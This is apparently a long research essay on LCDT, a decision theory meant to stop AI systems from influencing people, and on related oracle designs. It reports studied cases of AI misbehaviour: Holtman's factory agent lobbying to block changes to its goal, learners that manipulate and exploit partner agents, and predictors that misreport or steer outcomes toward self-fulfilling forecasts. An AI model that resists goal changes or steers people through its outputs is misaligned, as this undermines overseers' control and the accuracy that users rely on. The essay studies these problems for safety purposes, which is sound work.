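Nobody in the comment thread reported building an LCDT system, so the closest evidence comes from systems with related kinds of blindness. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. At first it earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, people change its goal so that it loses 2 points for each petrol car. In each time step it can build ten cars of either kind, or nine petrol cars and use the rest of its resources to lobby people to delay the change.

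An ordinary agent lobbied against a change to its goal whenever lobbying was effective enough, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the change altogether. Holtman's safety layer removes the motive to lobby by compensating the agent. When people give it a new goal, it receives exactly the difference between what it could have expected to earn under the old goal and under the new one. In the basic simulation, an agent with this layer never lobbied, however much lobbying power it had.

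Holtman proved that, until people change the goal, such an agent acts exactly as if they never will, even if its model of the world predicts the change perfectly. He called this effect "bureaucratic blindness", after civil servants who keep applying a policy until the day it ends, though they know that it will end and why. He considered the effect useful because it keeps the people in charge of the policy in control.

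The blind agent also wastes resources. In one version, the agent could stop production for one step to build machinery that raised its output from 10 to 16 petrol cars per step. An ordinary agent invested only if it could at least break even before the goal changed. The blind agent invested even when its only opportunity came at the sixth step, giving up 10 petrol cars to build machinery it never used.

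In another version, the machines for making electric cars would break at step 10 unless the agent spent step 3 on maintenance. The blind agent saw no future use for them and skipped the maintenance. After the change, it built electric cars for three steps, then the machines broke and it did nothing for the rest of the simulation. Holtman fixed this by deducting 10,000 points if the agent lost its ability to make electric cars. The agent then did the maintenance, but he noted that the penalty preserved only that ability. If people might later want the factory to make paperclips, the goal would need another term for that.

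The blindness in these simulations is narrower than LCDT's, because Holtman's agent ignores the prospect of a new goal but can plan around everything else that people do, including opening doors. In the factory, though, LCDT might do better. An LCDT system would expect people to change the goal at about the same time whatever it did, so it wouldn't lobby. With an accurate prior over its later decisions, it would also expect to build electric cars after the change, so it would have a reason to maintain the machines. In a harder version, where people would eventually attack the factory if it kept making unwanted petrol cars, Holtman's agent went back to lobbying, but only at middling levels of lobbying power. LCDT would remove that motive too, because it cuts the arrow from lobbying to people's decisions, but the system would then also have no reason to make useful requests of people.

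### Learners that ignore their influence on others

A larger body of experiments comes from reinforcement learning with several agents. The usual methods assume that an agent's environment doesn't change while the agent learns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption is false when the environment contains other learners, and that it leads to poor results when the agents' interests partly conflict.

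The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) uses a version in which two players who cooperate lose 1 point each per round, and two who defect lose 2 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3.

An LCDT player always defects in this game. Suppose its planning model gives the other player a probability c of cooperating. Defecting then scores −2(1 − c) = −2 + 2c, and cooperating scores −c − 3(1 − c) = −3 + 2c. Defecting is better by 1 point for any c, whatever the prior. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Against this player, LCDT loses 2 points in every round after the first, while steady cooperation would lose 1 per round.

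Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning to play a two-player game. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' strategies, a naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise its expected score V(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A learner using their method, LOLA, adjusts θ₁ to raise V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the other player is about to make as it learns. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, a LOLA learner has a reason to teach the other player to cooperate.

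Two naive learners defected almost constantly and scored −1.99 each per round. Two LOLA learners scored −1.04 each, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, the LOLA learner scored −1.28 and the naive one −1.54, so even the naive learner did better than it would have against another naive learner. In a second game, players collect coloured coins and harm each other by taking coins that aren't their own colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other player's strategy from its moves instead of reading it directly.

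Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the idea by training two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, on several repeated games. In the baseline, both copies were naive learners that updated after every 20-round episode. In the other condition, one copy, which the researchers call a shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for effects on how the other copy learned. The table gives average scores per round from both studies. Scores from different games or studies aren't comparable.

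| Game | Two naive learners | Learner that accounts for its influence | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues | −1.99 each | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies, Garcia Segura and colleagues | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
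| Stag hunt, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. About 90% of the naive pairs settled for hares, whereas a shaper consistently got both players to hunt stags. An LCDT agent gives up this kind of harmless influence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped, until it was taking nearly everything. A designer might well want to rule that out. The same method produced both results, but the players' interests conflicted only in the prisoner's dilemma.

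The games also show that a system can hurt itself by ignoring its influence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive copy ended up with a tenth of what it got from mutual defection. LCDT always defects, so it wouldn't fail in quite this way, because a player that exploits it can't lead it into cooperating. In other games, a partner that knew an LCDT system's prior could predict its choices and exploit them.

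These experiments only indirectly show how much an LCDT system would lose by ignoring its effect on other agents' decisions. A naive learner ignores its effect on how the other player learns, but it accounts for how that player's current strategy responds to its moves. It can discover that defecting against tit-for-tat brings retaliation, which LCDT ignores. Although LCDT leaves out more than a naive learner does, the naive learner's failures can't be taken as a lower limit on LCDT's losses. They depend partly on where its learning happens to settle, and a planner with an accurate full model might avoid some of them.

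Learners that account for their influence can still model it imperfectly. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes its opponent is naive, even when the opponent also uses LOLA. Each player then expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return, which can disturb an otherwise stable outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving a naive learner the shaper's extra information about past rounds wasn't enough to produce shaping, which suggests that the longer training horizon mattered. But they used one small model in games with two choices per player and single-word moves, so their results don't show how large models would behave if they could also talk and negotiate.

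Weis and colleagues found that agents can learn to cooperate without a special mechanism for modelling how the other player learns. Their agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by playing half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which they faced. When the researchers told them who the opponent was, or had them play only against another learner, the agents defected.

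The researchers tested the following explanation step by step. An agent with unknown opponents has to work out how each one plays and adapt to it. This makes the agent exploitable, so other learners discover how to push it into cooperating on bad terms. When two agents that have both learned to exploit others this way meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training strengthens that cooperation. The two conditions that led to defection removed the agents' reason to study their opponents. LCDT would instead leave them able to study an opponent but unable to act on how it would respond to them.

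Games between exact copies are a separate case. Meulemans and colleagues analyse agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world, so they treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent cooperates with its copy in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma because it expects the copy to make the same choice. LCDT and CDT agents both defect, since neither copy's choice causes the other's and LCDT therefore has no causal link to cut. A consequence-blind oracle is designed to give up this form of cooperation.

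## Which useful work the restricted system can still do

A system that can't plan through other people's decisions will be poor at negotiation and teamwork, but plenty of useful work needs neither. In several of the test problems in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, LCDT finds no arrow to cut and decides exactly as CDT would. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger rest their case for the theory on jobs of that kind. Whether the restriction makes a system uncompetitive therefore depends on what its users want done:

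| Job | Does success depend on how somebody responds to the output? | What LCDT loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an eclipse | No | Nothing |
| Writing a proof that a program checks | No | Nothing, if the proof is a single output |
| Writing what a particular expert would write | No | Nothing, unless the system runs agents inside itself to work it out |
| Forecasting an event that readers can affect | Partly | Some accuracy |
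| Teaching or negotiating, scored by the result | Yes | Nearly everything |
| Running a project with several helpers | Yes | Nearly all planning |

A proof checker follows fixed rules and isn't an agent, so a system using LCDT still has a motive to write a good proof. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that predict text, argues that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. The system's usefulness therefore depends largely on how much it can do by writing what a capable person would write.

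### Simulating someone capable

Shimi and Hubinger suggest HCH as the capable agent to imitate. In HCH, a human answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of which can put questions to further copies, and so on. Nobody could assemble this arrangement, but a system with a good model of one human might work out what HCH would answer. An LCDT system scored on how closely its output matches HCH's answer can still choose its output to score well. HCH's answer doesn't depend on the system's output, so LCDT has no arrow to cut between the two, and the arrow from the output to the score stays in place.

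An ordinary CDT system could do the same job, but it would have a reason to cheat. If it could alter its own model of HCH, it might make the simulated humans always give the same answer, which is easy to match. LCDT removes that motive because the simulated humans are labelled as agents. Hubinger claimed that an LCDT system imitating a reasonably accurate model of HCH would be aligned, and that he knew of no other decision theory for which this was true. He liked that the system could work on simulating efficiently, for example by dividing its computing time between methods, without manipulating what it simulates.

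One commenter objected that a system can't imitate HCH without thinking about long-term consequences, because HCH does. Shimi replied that the simulator and the person simulated have different goals. The system may work through a ten-year plan because the simulated human would, but it doesn't choose its output to make the plan happen.

Shimi's distinction implies that a system using LCDT can avoid the delegation failures described earlier by imitating someone who delegates well. A robot that plans for itself under LCDT never asks anyone to open a door, but one that imitates a courier does, because the courier would ask. Similarly, a system that imitates a good manager writes careful instructions for a coding model, even though its planning model gives careless instructions the same chance of producing working code. Imitation lets the system influence others usefully without giving it a motive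 of its own to influence people.

Imitating a person also brings back whatever else that person does. If the manager flatters clients, so does the system, and if the manager writes confusing emails, the system has no incentive to write clearer ones. Shimi accepted that such a system could produce deceptive outputs when the person it simulates is deceptive, but he expected it at least not to hide how the simulation works. LCDT's safety then depends on which person the system simulates. A system trained on recorded behaviour could imitate people too, but Shimi thought simulation was more powerful because it can also model ideal processes that nobody has observed, such as HCH.

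### Agents inside the simulation

Joe Collman's main objection was that an efficient simulation of humans probably contains agents. Under LCDT, the system assumes that it can't affect what agents decide, so it can't sensibly adjust a simulation made of them.

Suppose the system must decide how much computing time to give one of the simulated humans. The simulation's final answer matches HCH's in 90% of cases with plenty of time and in 60% with little time. A match earns one point, and using the extra time subtracts 0.05 points. A CDT system expects 0.85 points with the extra time and 0.6 without it, so it uses the extra time. But if the simulated human has an agent label and the system's prior treats the two settings as equally likely, the planning model assigns a 75% chance of a match to both. The system then chooses little time to avoid the 0.05-point penalty, and the simulation's answer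 fails to match HCH's in 40% of cases.

Hubinger accepted this concern for systems that run agents inside themselves, though he thought that predicting HCH without running any agents would be safer anyway. He added that the system would need to break its own decision into many small computations and know which of them to label as agents. He thought that every theory based on CDT has trouble with decisions nested inside decisions, and he hoped that newer mathematics for describing cause and effect would help.

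Collman doubted that a simulation of an agent could avoid being an agent itself. If it responds to every input as the agent would, it is an agent as far as its behaviour goes. Engineers might build it from parts that aren't individually agents, but humans are also made of such parts, and LCDT shouldn't permit manipulating humans on those grounds. He also worried that a change that usually makes a useful component more useful might occasionally turn it into an agent by accident. A system that ignores its influence on agents can't take care to avoid creating them.

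Engineers could avoid all this by fixing the simulator in advance and having the system only report the result. The system then adjusts nothing, but LCDT contributes little. Collman raised roughly this objection. He could picture LCDT as a useful wrapper around a simulation, but couldn't see its decisions contributing much to the result. If the result comes mostly from the simulation, developers have to make the simulation safe, and he saw no reason why that would be easier than making an agent safe.

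### What the defence assumes about HCH

Hubinger's claim also depends on HCH being both aligned and capable. His co-author, Shimi, was less sure of this and wrote that he wasn't convinced HCH would be free of deception.

Koen Holtman worried that the chain of consultations might amplify errors in the model of the human. If each human consults two copies and the chain goes six levels down, the answer draws on 127 simulated humans. If each has a 1% chance of making a mistake that a real human wouldn't, and one such mistake spoils the answer, only 28% of answers are right. Collman was more hopeful, provided that the model accurately estimates its own error. A human told that the answers from lower levels are approximate can check them against one another, so uncertainty might grow instead of error.

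Nobody can check the result against HCH, since HCH has never existed. Hudson and Treutlein raise this problem for any prediction about an imaginary world. Without that check, training may favour a version of the world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a related but more practical idea. Users would describe some circumstances to a predictive model, such as a long pause in AI development, and ask what human researchers would write in them. But the more remarkable the work they ask for, the more likely the model is to attribute it to an AI. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists and could fake any evidence. If the circumstances users describe have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of really occurring, they are about ten times as likely to be faked as real, and the model will probably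 write what the hostile AI would write.

Users can keep each request modest and run many in parallel, but if each run has an independent chance p of predicting a hostile AI, they should expect one to do so after about 1/p runs. The paper concludes that this method can't safely do anything beyond what some conceivable group of humans could do. LCDT doesn't raise that limit, because a system that ignores its own influence is still predicting the same agents.

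### Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer

Other designs also aim to prevent steering, but without changing how the system models other agents. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when its answer is hidden. In Holtman's comparison, LCDT breaks the causal chain at the last link, where influence enters a person's decision, while the counterfactual oracle breaks it at the first, where the answer leaves the oracle. Breaking the first link also stops influence through trading software or a printing press, so nobody has to decide what counts as an agent.

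Hudson and Treutlein describe how developers might train a restricted system by hiding a small random share of its answers until the truth is known and updating the model only on those. This is slow, since hiding 1% of answers yields only 100 training examples from 10,000 questions, and users have to do without an answer in those 100 cases. Users who really want an answer may ask again in different words. The second answer then affects the world in which the first is scored, which brings back the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts.

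Users get a forecast of a world in which they weren't told the forecast. For the village that leaves when it hears a flood warning, a counterfactual oracle would put the chance of deaths at 90%, which is what an official needs to know when deciding whether to warn people. The forecast is much less useful to an official deciding, after the warning, how many ambulances to keep nearby.

The design fails when several oracles exist, because together they can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, as the two oracles that predicted semiconductor prices did. With n oracles, each one predicts a world where people have received the other n − 1 oracles' answers.

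Developers could instead ask about a world where the oracle doesn't exist, but people in that world would also want an answer and would build another oracle. Asking about a world where nobody can build oracles avoids this, but Hudson and Treutlein point out that such a world differs so much from the real one that many of the answers would be of limited use. The answers might still include good alignment research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Hudson and Treutlein also know of no way to train an oracle to answer questions about such a world, because those questions never get resolved.

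*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a further difficulty for systems that predict text. People rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model told that people ignored its answer may infer that something strange has happened, perhaps that a deceptive AI has already taken over. The situation is less strange if people commit in advance to letting a random number determine whether they ignore the answer, but the model may still consider it possible that somebody tampered with the number. The paper is generally pessimistic about this approach and suggests that users would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI in it.

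### Forecasts for each possible response

Users can ask what will happen under each response they might make, instead of imagining that nobody responds. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses an epidemic as an example. The authorities order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half is therefore wrong because it leads to distancing, while a forecast of one half or below is wrong because many infections occur without distancing. But the paired forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the authorities do after reading it.

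In symbols, if F is the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome, the condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues prove that if only the causal graph is known, a correct forecast is certain to exist only when the graph guarantees that the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the response is known. The graph guarantees this when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome.

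An LCDT oracle loses no accuracy on such questions. The cut changes the probability that the planning model assigns to distancing, but not the predicted effects of distancing, so the planning model and the full model give the same two conditional forecasts. As with the regulator and the deposit guarantee, the oracle also has no incentive to misreport either forecast to steer the choice.

The list of responses has to be detailed enough, though. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants but doesn't say what they would order. The forecast can still affect which dish they choose. An LCDT oracle would average over the dishes people order after its usual forecasts, so it would still make some of the error it makes on ordinary questions.

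A predictor that accounts for its influence has an incentive to give false answers to conditional questions. In Hudson's example, certain hospital patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor reports both numbers accurately, the hospital gives the care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If it instead reports a 95% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected error falls to 0.09.

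Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this in general, and offer two ways around it. One is to reward the predictor for how well things turn out for the user, plus a bonus for accuracy too small to change which response looks best. The predictor then scores best when the hospital makes the right choice. But somebody has to specify what counts as a good result, which is the problem oracles were meant to avoid.

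Their other remedy takes away the reward for making events predictable. After n patients have received the same treatment, the hospital compares the forecast f with the share p̂ who died, and charges the predictor an estimated penalty of

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for luck, since even a perfect forecast rarely matches the observed share exactly. If the forecast was 20% and 15 of 50 patients died, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.0043, or about 0.006. On average, the penalty equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, so the oracle gains nothing by steering towards near-certain outcomes. The method needs at least two comparable cases for every response that occurs, so it suits hospitals but not presidential elections. It also doesn't ensure honest forecasts for treatments that nobody receives.

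### Setting two predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* handles untried treatments by rewarding each predictor for being more accurate than its rivals. With two predictors, each one's reward is the other's squared error minus its own. Making the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither's reward changes.

Suppose both predictors tell the hospital the same lie, that 95% will die with extra care. Their errors are equal, so each earns zero. The hospital believes the more hopeful forecast for each option, so if one predictor switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care. The honest predictor's expected error is 0.16 and the other's is 0.16 + 0.75², so the honest one earns the difference, about 0.56 points, which makes the shared lie unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth,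 and that the forecasts for that option are honest. He also proves that among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes, only this zero-sum kind can achieve this.

The user can still choose from a long list of options by splitting it in half, asking for forecasts conditional on continuing with each half, keeping the half with the better forecast, and repeating. A thousand options take about ten comparisons.

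Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities from eight variables describing the situation. A simulated user favoured actions with good predicted results. The training deliberately let the predictor improve its score by influencing the user's choice, and an ordinary predictor learned to do so. It became the most accurate about whichever action the user took, but after some early progress its accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the user stopped getting better results. Predictors trained on the zero-sum score kept getting more accurate, both about the action taken and across all actions, and the user's results kept improving.

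In a second experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. One method, which had the model compete against a second, slightly different set of its own predictions, reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. The predictor in these experiments was small, its world was artificial, and the training built in the effect of forecasts on choices. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism can work, but not how a large model would respond.

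The theory assumes that the predictors know the same things. If one is ignorant and answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, its squared error is always 0.25. The better-informed predictor can then improve its relative score by making the outcome more predictable, so it has as much motive to steer as it would without competition. Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but a copy that expects the other to give the same answer also expects to score zero whatever it says, so it has no reason to be honest. CDT and LCDT both avoid this problem because they treat the other copy's answer as fixed. An LCDT predictor wouldn't need competition to stop it steering, but competition could protect users if the restriction turned out to be imperfect.

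### An LCDT forecaster in a chain of forecasts

Proposals for oracles still mention LCDT, mostly as a possibility. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists it among the ways to get a consequence-blind predictor, but objects that controlling which decision theory a model learns seems extremely difficult, if decision theory is even the right way to describe a predictor. It doesn't object there that an LCDT predictor would be less capable. Leaving that objection out is reasonable for a system that only predicts, since the worst losses come in planning.

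Arun and Alex take a similar view in *Recursive forecasting*, a post that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026. They want good long-range forecasts from models that care only about rewards they will receive soon. Such a model might forecast next week's news carefully but answer a question about next year with whatever looks impressive today. They propose splitting a long-range question into a series of short-range ones. To forecast an election in November, developers ask the model in August what it will say in September about its October forecast. In September they ask what it will say in October, and in October they ask who will win. They reward each answer for matching the next one, and the last answer for matching the result.

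A published forecast can change how people vote, so the scheme faces the problem of self-fulfilling prophecies. Arun and Alex name LCDT models as one possible remedy, but add that the known remedies have their own problems and would need at least some modification here.

In August, an LCDT model would treat its own September answer as another agent's decision, so it would assume that nothing it says in August can change that answer. It could still predict the answer and earn the reward by matching it, so the chain should keep working. It would also have no reason to publish a startling forecast in August to make September's answer easier to guess.

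But its errors add up. Suppose the candidate's chance of winning is

0.2 + 0.2(a + s + o),

where a, s and o are the forecasts published in August, September and October. The self-fulfilling forecast is 50%. If the model's prior for each of its own forecasts has a mean of 0.3, it reports 38% in August, because it assumes that voters will see three forecasts averaging 30%. By September, voters have actually seen 38%, so it reports 39.6%, and in October it reports 41.5%. The true chance is then 43.8%. Each step is wrong by only about two points, but the August forecast is almost six points too low. Anybody watching would see the forecasts drift upwards every month. Training on those errors would reduce them, but it might do so by teaching the model to take its influence into account.

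LCDT would only partly help in a scenario that Arun and Alex use to show how self-fulfilling forecasts could do harm. Several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. It predicts a race, and the prediction comes true because every company speeds up to avoid falling behind. An LCDT forecaster would have no incentive to start the race. But it could still predict one if its prior led it to expect pessimistic forecasts and nervous companies, and the companies would react the same way.

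Arun and Alex also warn that a forecaster might skew its answers to please hostile AIs that it expects to control its rewards later. If those AIs decide case by case what to reward, an LCDT forecaster treats their decisions as independent of its answer and has no reason to please them. But a commenter under the LCDT post had already described how a hostile AI could get around this by setting up a very simple program that checks the answer and delivers the reward automatically. The program isn't an agent, so an LCDT forecaster still treats the program's output as depending on its answer.

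### Oracles in competition with agents

Arun and Alex note that steering becomes harder to control if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Developers could restrict the model to forecasting, but that might severely limit its usefulness. The same trade-off applies to every oracle, because an answer is useful only if someone acts on it. If a job takes 60 steps and a person needs five minutes to read and carry out the oracle's advice for each one, the job takes five hours. An agent that takes ten seconds a step finishes in ten minutes. As AI gets faster and cheaper, the person accounts for a growing share of the time and cost, so customers have more reason to replace the person with an agent.

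Agents can also think better because they can look things up, run experiments and hand parts of a problem to other systems, while an LCDT system assigns no value to a step that only informs a later decision. Imitating a skilled manager would recover some of this advantage, but only up to the manager's standard and only where developers have a good model of such a person. For software projects and office work, where much of the value lies in long chains of actions, the restricted system would probably do worse than an unrestricted one.

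Oracles can be worth studying even if they don't outcompete agents. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that an oracle might be powerful enough to change the course of AI development decisively while being easier to align than an agent. A single research result could matter more than a great deal of routine work, and careful developers could wait five hours for it. They also cite Steven Byrnes's argument that a system unaware that it can affect the world is much easier to keep from doing harm. This argument only partly applies to LCDT, because an LCDT system knows about its influence and ignores it only when choosing.

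A blind oracle might struggle even in a market of only oracles. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering without anyone training for it. In the earlier bank example, customers who choose forecasters by average squared error will prefer the oracle that falsely rules out a run to the blind one, and will rank the forecaster whose predictions are exactly right last. Customers who checked calibration instead would reverse this ranking.

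## Whether training would remove the restriction

Developers who build an oracle on LCDT will probably keep training it. Evan Hubinger argued in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that a system using LCDT would never choose to stop using it. Even if he is right, further training might remove the restriction.

### What the system would choose, and what training does to it

To abandon LCDT, the system would first have to use LCDT to decide to change how it makes decisions. Such a change would be meant to alter its later decisions, but LCDT treats those as independent of anything the system does now. Hubinger concluded that the system could never believe that modifying itself would achieve anything. The post includes test problems in which the system can rewrite its own algorithm, and there LCDT cuts every link leading out of the rewriting step. The system is then indifferent,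 and the post assumes that it will do nothing because that takes the least effort.

However, the system may sometimes gain points by rewriting itself. Suppose it could replace its decision procedure with a cruder one that saves 0.01 points of electricity. Its planning model predicts the same later decisions either way, so it makes the replacement, just as Collman's system deleted itself to free up memory. For the same reason, the system would do nothing to protect LCDT from changes that people make. Developers may welcome this, since a system that resisted correction would be dangerous, but it also means that the restriction lasts only as long as training doesn't change it.

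Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps in whichever direction improves the training score, regardless of the system's own decision theory. Hubinger's plan relies on such changes, because he wants developers to "tweak" an LCDT agent until it does the right thing in training. Suppose the right thing is to ask somebody to open a door. A tweak could achieve this by rewarding the request itself, by giving the system a habit of asking at doors, or by weakening the cut. If the score depends only on behaviour, all three tweaks get the same score.

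Whether training would remove the restriction largely depends on how it is implemented. If programmers write the cutting procedure as ordinary code around a learned causal model, gradient descent can't change the code, but it can change the code's inputs, including the agent labels and the prior. A delivery robot whose learned model stops labelling people as agents will start asking them to open doors, and will earn more reward for it. If the restriction is only a pattern in how one large network behaves, training can change any part of it.

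One commenter described a subtler way the restriction could fail. A system might observe that when agents much like itself did X, humans did Y in 90% of cases, and then value X at 0.9 times the worth of Y, while still believing that it can't influence anybody. A reply argued that this assumes an imperfect implementation, because a true LCDT system may learn the relationship but doesn't use it when deciding. However, training is likely to produce an imperfect implementation.

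### Training on historical records

Suppose an oracle learns from the records of 1,000 banks, 200 of which had runs, and nobody published a forecast for any of them. A blind oracle reports 0.2, and so does one that accounts for its influence, because it has none here. Both have an expected squared error of 0.16, so training can't favour either. They differ only once a newspaper prints their forecasts. On the earlier curve, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the blind oracle reports 0.25, while the other reports 0 to minimise its expected squared error.

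Hudson and Treutlein describe several other policies that would score equally well on such records. An oracle might try to maximise its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer, which would give it a reason to attract many easy questions quickly. It might try to minimise its total inaccuracy, which would make it prefer that people stop asking. Or it might try to be right in hindsight, which would lead it to use any later opportunity to make an old forecast come true. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that an oracle that ignores all its influence is "unlikely to arise by default", and that nobody knows how to arrange training to make one more likely.

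They are more hopeful about myopia, where an oracle considers each forecast in isolation. A reply to a commenter under their post said myopia would more likely than not arise by default, but that "there is no gradient pushing towards it" and nobody can yet test for it. Training on historical records also creates no pressure to remove LCDT's restriction from an oracle that already has it when training begins.

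### Retraining on outcomes that forecasts affected

The tie ends when developers train on what happened after people read the forecasts. In the bank example, when the blind oracle forecasts a 25% chance of a run, runs happen 32.5% of the time, so retraining on those outcomes moves its forecast to 32.5%. The next round moves it to 36.25%, and later rounds move it closer to the fixed point at 40%. An oracle that models copies of itself goes through the same steps.

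In LCDT's terms, the prior has changed. The oracle has learned that newspapers usually print forecasts near 0.4, so its planning model contains depositors who have read such forecasts. The oracle still gives a run the same probability whichever forecast it is considering. Retraining can therefore restore much of the accuracy that LCDT loses, without giving the oracle any motive to steer. But it also brings back self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the stock-market example when the prior followed the oracle's past answers.

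Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this kind of retraining settles down. Their condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts, as the largest shift in the distribution of outcomes per unit of change in the model. γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, the penalty for errors, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges if people's reactions are weak compared with how sharply the loss rises away from the single best forecast. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

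For squared error on a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The bank example meets this condition, with an ε of 0.5. If the forecast starts at 0.25, the formula of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that it will be within 0.1 percentage points of 0.4 after 11 rounds. It actually gets that close after eight.

Retraining may never settle if the reaction to the forecast is too strong. Perdomo and colleagues describe an event that never happens if the forecast is at least one half and always happens if the forecast is lower. Congestion on a road might behave like this if every driver followed the same app. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants altered details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants' response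 was weak, and diverged when it was strong.

Real retraining is harder because it uses a limited number of outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for finite samples only when ε is below γ/(2β), and the bank example is exactly at that limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Retraining might still converge, but if each round covers only 100 banks, chance alone typically moves the observed share of runs by about five percentage points, which is more than the gap left after two rounds.

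They also prove that the stable forecast and the best-scoring forecast can't be further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. In the bank example, this limit is 1, the whole range of possible forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee that an honest forecaster will also score well. The stable forecast there is 0.4, and the best-scoring forecast is 0.

### Whether the gradient passes through people's reactions

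Retraining leaves the oracle blind because each update treats the outcomes as given. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a stop-gradient, a point in the calculation where the training software keeps a number but ignores how it depends on the forecast. The difference lies in whether the gradient is inside or outside the average over outcomes. If S(p, y) is the error of forecast p when the outcome is y, the two versions are

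E[∂S(p, y)/∂p] and ∂E[S(p, y)]/∂p,

where in both cases y is drawn using the true chance f(p). The first version asks how the forecast should have differed given what happened. The second also counts how a different forecast would have changed what happened.

For the bank and squared error, the first gradient is p − 0.4, which is zero at the fixed point. The second has an extra term, 0.5(1 − 2p), because the forecast changes how likely a run is. The second gradient is therefore 0.1 for every p, so lowering the forecast always lowers the expected error. The table shows both kinds of training from a forecast of 0.25, with a step size of 0.5.

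| Updates | Forecast if outcomes are taken as given | Forecast if the effect on outcomes counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.391 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0 |

With this step size, the middle column matches the sequence from full retraining. Average squared error still ranks the accurate forecast below the false one, so developers who judged progress by that measure alone would choose the second method.

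Ordinary supervised training follows the first version automatically, because no software can calculate the derivative of depositors' reactions to a forecast. Treutlein and Hudson list several common methods that follow the second version. A policy-gradient method tries slightly different forecasts at random and makes the ones that score better more likely. Q-learning estimates a score for every possible forecast and picks the highest. Neither has to model the depositors, because the scores already reflect their reactions.

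Training can put only weak pressure on an oracle to drop the restriction. Suppose a policy-gradient method compares forecasts of 0.2 and 0.3 for similar banks. Their average squared errors are 0.22 and 0.23, but individual errors vary so much that the method needs about 4,500 forecasts of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. Few newspapers will ever print that many forecasts of bank runs, though a chatbot can collect that many reactions in an afternoon.

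### Rewards that depend on other people's help

Training pushes against the restriction much more strongly when a task needs somebody's cooperation. LCDT keeps the delivery robot silent at the closed door, although asking would earn it about 0.85 points more on average, so at first there is no asking for training to reinforce. But most reinforcement learning adds some randomness to a system's actions, and language models already choose their words partly at random. If the robot accidentally asks in one of every hundred deliveries, those deliveries score higher on average, and training makes asking more likely.

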